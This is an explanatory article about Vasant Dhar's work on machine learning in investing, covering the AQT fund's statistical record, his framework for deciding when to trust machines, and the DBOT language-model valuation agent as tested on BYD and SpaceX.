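The 54% is estimated from past data and may not hold if competitors find the same pattern or the market changes. In a 2020 opinion article, *Machine Learning Won't Crack the Stock Market*, Dhar wrote that there was no code to crack, only a constant search for an edge. He added that a program's performance tends to decline as it manages more money.

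### The AQT record

SCT Capital's *AQT Program :: Historical Returns* (2011) covers the period from August 20, 2009 to June 23, 2011, when investors could access the program through Deutsche Bank's dbSelect platform.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cumulative gross return | 13.03% |
| Compound annual return | 6.88% |
| Annualized volatility | 9.07% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.76 |
| Best and worst months | +4.97% and −3.71% |
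| Months with a gain | 14 of 23 (the first and last are partial) |

The Sharpe ratio here is 6.88 divided by 9.07, with no risk-free return subtracted. This makes little difference, since short-term US interest rates were close to zero at the time. More importantly, these are gross returns, so investors would have earned less after fees.

The record is consistent with skill, but the period is too short to rule out luck. With volatility of 9.07% a year, the standard error of an average annual return over 1.84 years is 9.07 ÷ √1.84, or about 6.7 percentage points. The measured return of 6.88% is only about one standard error above zero, and a rough 95% range for the program's true average runs from −6% to +20%. A program with no skill would do at least this well about 15% of the time. The count of winning months is also inconclusive, because a fair coin gives 14 or more heads in 23 tosses about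 20% of the time. At the same Sharpe ratio, the program would need almost seven years of returns to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

It also starts eleven years after the firm's founding. Attain Capital's *MFA Update*, a brokerage's note on a meeting with the firm, called AQT "relatively new." A Bloomberg article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses how AI is impacting investing* (2017) conflates the two dates, saying that Dhar had founded the $350 million program twenty years earlier as one of the first machine-learning hedge funds. In NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar is quoted in a feature story* (2018), Bloomberg said that he had run an AI-powered fund for about a decade, which fits AQT much better.

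No later returns for AQT appear to be public. Preqin lists two active SCT funds but reserves the details for subscribers. Thirteen AI funds gained an average of 10.6% a year in the six years through 2016, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Best Practice AI. That was better than hedge funds in general but worse than the stock market. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether AQT was among them. The $350 million indicates investors' confidence in the program but not their returns.

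The claim that SCT was among the first machine-learning funds is plausible but rests largely on biographies and press descriptions. HKSYU's *Prof DHAR Vasant*, a speaker's biography, gives a track record of over 20 years, far longer than the published one. Dhar was certainly applying machine learning to markets in the 1990s, and the firm dates from 1998, but it is less clear when SCT first offered outside investors a fund that relied on machine learning. The firm says that AQT's newer strategies use an automated learning procedure, which suggests that some of the older ones did not.

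### Later work

Kelly (2007), in *HAL 9000-Style Machines, Kubrick's Fantasy, Outwit Traders*, reported that Dhar was also trying to program a computer to predict how unexpected events, such as an executive's sudden death, would affect a company's stock. But in a Bloomberg interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar is quoted in a feature article on machine learning*, he said that events such as the trade war influenced his fund's positions only indirectly, through patterns in prices and volatilities. Outside the fund, he co-founded Deep Blue Analytics in 2012, a consulting company that applies data analysis to commercial problems, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar is featured as one of 12 top AI professionals*.

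Dhar later moved toward deep learning. In *Transforming Finance Into Vision* (2019), Dhar, Sun and Batra turned several simultaneous price series into an image so that a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition, could process them together. They trained the network on simulated series in which some prices followed others in known ways, then applied it to real markets. This works only if the simulated relationships resemble the real ones closely enough. They used the method to identify regime shifts, which are changes in the way a market behaves. Recognizing such a shift could help a trader decide when to stop relying on an old pattern.

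By 2026 Dhar was using vision models in his own work, which he compared to the technology in driverless cars. He told Sincere that his algorithms still traded every day and that he was working with sovereign wealth funds on systematic signals for trading commodities. He did not name the funds or give any returns.

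## The Damodaran Bot and the question of when to trust a machine

In his 2015 editorial, Dhar argued that whether people should trust their money to a robot depends on how long they plan to hold their investments. NYU Stern's *Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?* (2015) summarizes a discussion he had that October with his colleague Scott Galloway. Dhar said that machines had already taken over high-frequency trading, where decisions are numerous and there is plenty of data to learn from. He considered long-term investors far more insightful than machines, although most of them had done poorly too. Ten years later, Dhar recalled to The Motley Fool that Galloway had concluded that trading floors would disappear while venture capital and private equity were safe, and that he had agreed.

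The following year he extended the question to decisions of all kinds. In a *Harvard Business Review* article, excerpted in NYU Stern's *In a feature article, Professor Vasant Dhar discusses artificial intelligence* (2016), he proposed a "risk-oriented framework" for dividing decisions between people and machines. He based it on 25 years of building prediction systems for finance, health care, education and sports. The framework sorts problems along two independent dimensions, how predictable they are and how serious an error would be.

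### The automation frontier

Dhar's 2025 book, *Thinking With Machines*, plots these dimensions on a chart he calls the trust heatmap. According to Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter article about the book, one axis runs from totally random to a sure thing and the other from no cost of error to a very high one. On this chart, the automation frontier separates decisions to hand to a machine, because it rarely errs or its errors do little harm, from decisions a person should keep.

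Suppose a trading program wins or loses $1,000 on each trade and has the 54% success rate that Dhar calls excellent. Its losses average $460 per trade. Suppose also that a driverless car has one serious crash in a million trips, at a cost of $10 million. The car errs far less often than the program, and its crashes cost an average of only $10 per trip. Most people would still be more reluctant to trust the car, because one of its errors can kill someone and no later success makes up for that.

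The choice also depends on how well a person would do, which neither axis measures. If human drivers crash twice in a million trips, the car prevents one crash per million, but if they crash once in two million, it adds one crash every two million trips. The decision therefore depends on a very small difference between two error rates that are hard to measure. After 1,000 independent trades, the program's owner knows its success rate to within about three percentage points. But even after three million trips without a crash, the car's maker could say with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below one in a million.

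Even that holds only if future trips resemble past ones. A car tested in a dry city has an unknown error rate in snow, as does a trading program in a new kind of market. This is the framework's main weakness. It gives clear advice when both quantities are known, but people most need advice about new systems and conditions.

Part of Dhar's answer is that a system's place on the chart can change. Driverless cars have sensor errors and can misjudge their surroundings, but he writes in the book that "we may look back at 2025 as an inflection point" for them. He also told Sincere that he would let AI choose his investments only if he had already tested the system's outputs, and that he would want to see how much its answers changed with a different investment thesis. Such testing is practical for short-term trading, which produces new results every day, but harder for long-term investments, which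 may take years to prove right or wrong.

### Why long-term investing resisted automation

Dhar had not expected machines to learn long-term investing because it produces too few results to learn from. Over 30 years, a program that trades one market daily gets about 7,500 results, while one that holds each investment for a year gets 30. In 2015 he discussed the problem with Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at NYU Stern whom many on Wall Street call the "dean of valuation", and they concluded that it would be too hard to build a program that reproduced Damodaran's thinking.

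Dhar and Sedoc (2025) write in *DBOT* that valuation was hard to automate because nobody had written down the theory completely enough to program it, and there were too few examples for a program to learn it from data. Investment firms relied instead on factor models, which explain a stock's return by features such as the company's size or its price relative to its book value. Dhar and Sedoc regard these features as surface characteristics that leave out context, such as a change in competition just beginning to appear in the news.

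Large language models reopened the question because they could already reason about companies and events in ordinary language. After ChatGPT was released, Dhar went back to Damodaran, who agreed to let him try. Damodaran was an unusually good subject because he had published thousands of valuations, along with his spreadsheets, lectures and a blog that by his own count runs to more than 3,000 pages. João Sedoc, an NYU colleague who specializes in language models, joined the project.

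A language model alone was not good enough. In early November 2024, Dhar and Sedoc asked ChatGPT for a yes or no on whether to buy each of five investments with a one-year horizon: the S&P 500, Microsoft, Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese carmaker BYD. It approved all but Nvidia. Minutes later they asked again without requiring a yes or no, and it listed pros and cons. When they pressed for a decision, it reversed its answers on Nvidia and BYD.

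Dhar and Sedoc then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on Damodaran's blog, *Musings on Markets*, which means they continued the model's training on his posts. The resulting model wrote in his style, though Dhar later told The Motley Fool that it "didn't sound like him". It did not reproduce his analysis, and its valuations were not credible. Dhar and Sedoc attribute the failure to how the model produced its numbers. Damodaran calculates a value in a spreadsheet and then writes about it, whereas the model generated a value from its internal parameters without using a valuation tool. His posts contain the results of his calculations and his arguments about them, so a model can learn to write similar posts without learning to do the calculations.

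Dhar and Sedoc tried Gemini 1.5 and o3-mini in "deep research" mode, in which a model plans a search, reads the sources and writes up the findings. These models did better, but their reports mostly combined other people's valuations and news stories, and treated the company's cash flows superficially.

### Stories and numbers

Dhar and Sedoc went back and divided Damodaran's method, which he calls "stories to numbers", into its parts. The story begins with what Dhar calls a framing question. When Damodaran valued Nvidia in June 2023, he asked whether AI was an incremental technology or a disruptive one. A disruptive technology can create a much larger market, but the market's size and profit margins are harder to predict. He then asked what had happened to suppliers in earlier disruptions, and found a few big winners and many losers. He judged that Nvidia would probably be a winner, which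 implied a low risk of failure and therefore a lower cost of capital.

The numbers go into a spreadsheet that Damodaran calls the Ginzu. It estimates the cash a company will generate for its investors each year and discounts it, because money in the future is worth less than money now. In simplified form, the cash flow in a year is

cash flow = sales × operating margin × (1 − tax rate) − increase in sales ÷ sales-to-capital ratio

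and the value of the company's operations is the sum of ten years of discounted cash flows plus a terminal value for everything after that. Four inputs, the value drivers, do most of the work. The figures below come from a valuation of BYD that DBOT produced on November 4, 2024.

| Value driver | Meaning | Assumption for BYD |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | Yearly increase in sales | 10% next year, then 7%, falling to 4.37% in the long run |
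| Operating margin | Share of sales left after operating costs | 5% next year, rising to 7% |
| Cost of capital | Yearly return that investors require | 8.89%, falling to 8.70% |
| Sales-to-capital ratio | Sales gained per unit of money invested | 1.2, rising to 1.6 |

BYD's sales in the base year were about 682 billion yuan, though the report prints dollar signs. On these assumptions, sales rise by 68 billion the next year, and profit after tax is about 31 billion. BYD has to invest 57 billion to achieve that growth, so its cash flow is about −26 billion. Most of the value therefore lies far in the future, and the terminal value accounts for 89% of DBOT's estimate of what BYD's operations were worth.

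DBOT does this work with a group of agents, each a language model with instructions for one part of the job. One fills in the spreadsheet from financial databases. Others collect analysts' forecasts, compare similar companies, vary the value drivers, and search the news for anything that should change them. A supervising agent calls each of these in turn, and then the language model chooses which to call next, based on what the agents have returned and how far its estimate is from the market price. When the estimate settles, a writer and a critic prepare the report. The published version used models from the GPT-4o series, but the design allows others. Dhar and Sedoc noticed better reasoning when they tried GPT-4.5, Gemini 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they give no scores.

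DBOT takes a few minutes to value a company, so it could cover the whole S&P 500 in a day, which was Dhar's original plan. He told The Motley Fool that he had since become more interested in letting people test scenarios, such as what Apple would be worth if tariffs rose. PLANET had let managers test scenarios in much the same way forty years earlier.

### The BYD test

In its BYD report, DBOT valued the shares at 420.60, when the market price was 253.60. It valued the company several times that October and November, and Dhar and Sedoc found the results remarkably stable. The tone of the reports, however, grew more cautious as the news turned to tariffs. Dhar and Sedoc note that the stock had risen considerably by the time they wrote the paper in April 2025, and they say they found no errors in the BYD report.

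The report appears to contain a serious error. DBOT divided the value of the whole company by 1,098 million shares, the number BYD then had listed in Hong Kong, and left out about 1.8 billion more in Shenzhen. With all 2.9 billion shares, the same equity value comes to about 159 yuan per share, well below the market price, and the recommendation changes from buy to sell. If so, the later rise in the stock counts against the valuation.

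The report's sensitivity table is also doubtful. Raising the operating margin from 6% to 8% adds only about 6% to the value of a share. If BYD permanently earned a third more on every sale, its value should rise much more, given how much of it lies in the terminal value. Either the table changed the margin for only a few years or the figures did not come from the full spreadsheet. The report also gives BYD's target margin as 7.75% in one passage and 7% in another.

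A stable system can still be wrong, since a program could miscount the shares in the same way every time. Dhar and Sedoc treat stability as essential for trust, and a system whose answer changes with the wording of a question is hard to rely on.

Damodaran reviewed the report and called it "for the most part, well done", though about twice as long as it needed to be. He didn't mention the share count in his published comments. Asked what was missing, he gave three questions he would have started with. Would the move to electric cars be as smooth as predicted, or would hybrids make a comeback? What role would the Chinese government play? And would the market split, with BYD selling cheaper cars and Tesla more expensive ones? Each affects a value driver; for instance, BYD's margins would suffer if it could sell only at the low end.

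DBOT could not come up with comparable questions on its own, which Dhar and Sedoc present as its main shortcoming. They compare Damodaran to the "superforecasters" studied by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. These forecasters start with a base rate, such as how often recessions have occurred in the past century, before looking at the details of the case. Damodaran told them that his students also struggle to frame questions. Dhar and Sedoc expect that, for the foreseeable future, an expert will supply the questions and DBOT will do the analysis. By 2026 Dhar was describing DBOT to Sincere as a tool that values a company from a thesis the user provides.

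The paper does not systematically test DBOT's accuracy. It emphasizes that researchers could run the program on past data but reports no such backtest. A fair one would be difficult, because the recent text used to train a language model includes how the companies of ten years ago turned out. The paper also does not report the contest that Dhar had in mind in spring 2024. Damodaran recalls in *The AI Bogeyman is coming* that Dhar phoned him that semester to say the bot was ready for a trial against the best students in his class. Dhar and Sedoc also got DBOT to write convincing optimistic and pessimistic reports on BYD from the same numbers, so a persuasive story is weak evidence that a valuation is right. They worry that ordinary investors would trust such a story too much.

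### SpaceX

SpaceX gave DBOT a harder case when it went public in June 2026. The company combined a rocket business, the Starlink satellite internet service and the AI company xAI. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *SpaceX's $1.8 trillion IPO*, it had lost about $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.7 billion. Dhar gave Sincere three valuations:

| Source | Value | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
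|---|---|---|
| Public offering | $1.77 trillion | 95 |
| Damodaran | About $1.2 trillion | 64 |
| DBOT | About $600 billion | 32 |

Dhar explained that DBOT had found too much uncertainty in the AI business, which needed enormous investment for an unclear payoff, and that Damodaran had taken the company's numbers more at face value. However, Damodaran's main doubt was also about xAI, according to Oninvest's *SpaceX IPO stymied by AI*. The prospectus put the total market for SpaceX's businesses at more than $28 trillion, and he accepted as reasonable only the $2 trillion or so for launches and communications. Doubts about the AI business therefore seem to have lowered both valuations, but by different amounts.

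A small disagreement about the future can produce a gap of this size. Suppose that SpaceX would eventually generate $48 billion a year for investors and that this amount would grow by 4% a year forever. A simple formula for the value of such a stream is

value = yearly cash flow ÷ (cost of capital − growth rate)

With a cost of capital of 8%, the result is 48 ÷ 0.04, or $1.2 trillion. At 12%, it is 48 ÷ 0.08, or $600 billion. The higher cost of capital halves the valuation without any arithmetic error, and halving the expected cash flow would have the same effect.

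The bot was built to value companies as Damodaran does, but it valued SpaceX at half his figure, so it failed to imitate him in this case. It could still be the better forecaster, but investors will not know for years how much cash SpaceX's AI business generates, and until then the share price mostly reflects what other investors expect. Dhar and Sedoc had already noted that value investors tend to sell big winners too early, as Damodaran says he did with Nvidia and Facebook. The bot's low figure could also be the result of exaggerating this tendency.

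DBOT's report compares its value drivers with those implied by the market price. Making the same comparison with Damodaran's drivers, changing one at a time, would show which assumption accounts for the $600 billion gap. Running the bot repeatedly with differently worded theses would show whether it reliably produces a gap of that size. Dhar described neither check to Sincere. Until both are done, the gap is a reason to examine the assumptions but not evidence of insight. By Dhar's own standard, a decision to buy or sell SpaceX based on DBOT's valuation alone would fall on the human side of the automation frontier, because the cost of an error is high and the error rate is unknown.

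### Writing for a general audience

Wiley published *Thinking With Machines: The Brave New World of AI*, with a foreword by Galloway, on November 18, 2025 (Porchlight Books, *Thinking with Machines*, 2025). Dhar also hosts a podcast, *Brave New World*, about how technology is changing humanity, and writes a Substack newsletter. His *Psychology Today* column shares the book's title. In one installment, *What Does it Mean to Be Human?* (2026), Dhar argued that AI makes possible work that would cost far too much to do by hand.

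Dhar expects AI to divide humanity into those whose abilities it amplifies and those it disempowers, a theme of the book that he takes up again in another column, *Are You Obsolete?*, reposted on QOSHE. He told The Motley Fool that handing every question to ChatGPT is "the surest way of going into cognitive decline." His evidence is that his own sense of direction seems to have weakened since he began relying on digital maps. He now sometimes finds his way without them to keep it in practice. Damodaran makes a similar complaint about GPS in his slides and worries that people who look up every answer will lose the habit of reasoning, but neither man cites a study that measures the effect.

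Dhar's second concern is that machines are becoming gatekeepers. A job applicant may now face an AI that screens the application and even conducts the interview. He fears that people will gradually give up control this way without deciding to, and without any machine having harmful aims. Although he wants everyone involved in the response, he puts the main burden on individuals to watch how they use AI. That approach suits the problem of dependence better than the problem of gatekeeping, because an applicant can choose to write without ChatGPT but usually can't choose how an employer screens candidates.

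Dhar and Sedoc want regulators to consider treating autonomous AI investors as a new class of entity, and to settle who is accountable when one loses a great deal of money or breaks the law. In 2015 Dhar raised the prospect of machines competing with one another as human investors do, according to NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Professor Vasant Dhar evaluates the capabilities of machines* (2015). By 2026 he also had a broader worry, that machines might herd. If many investors act on the same AI's signals, he told Sincere, an error could cause a much larger shock. He thought markets were "not even close" to that point and did not know whether AI would make them more or less stable on balance.

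Herding also complicates the automation frontier, which rates one decision at a time. The cost of following a machine's mistaken signal depends on how many other investors trust the same machine. An investor who follows it alone loses some money, but thousands who all try to sell at once can drive the price down and add to their own losses.
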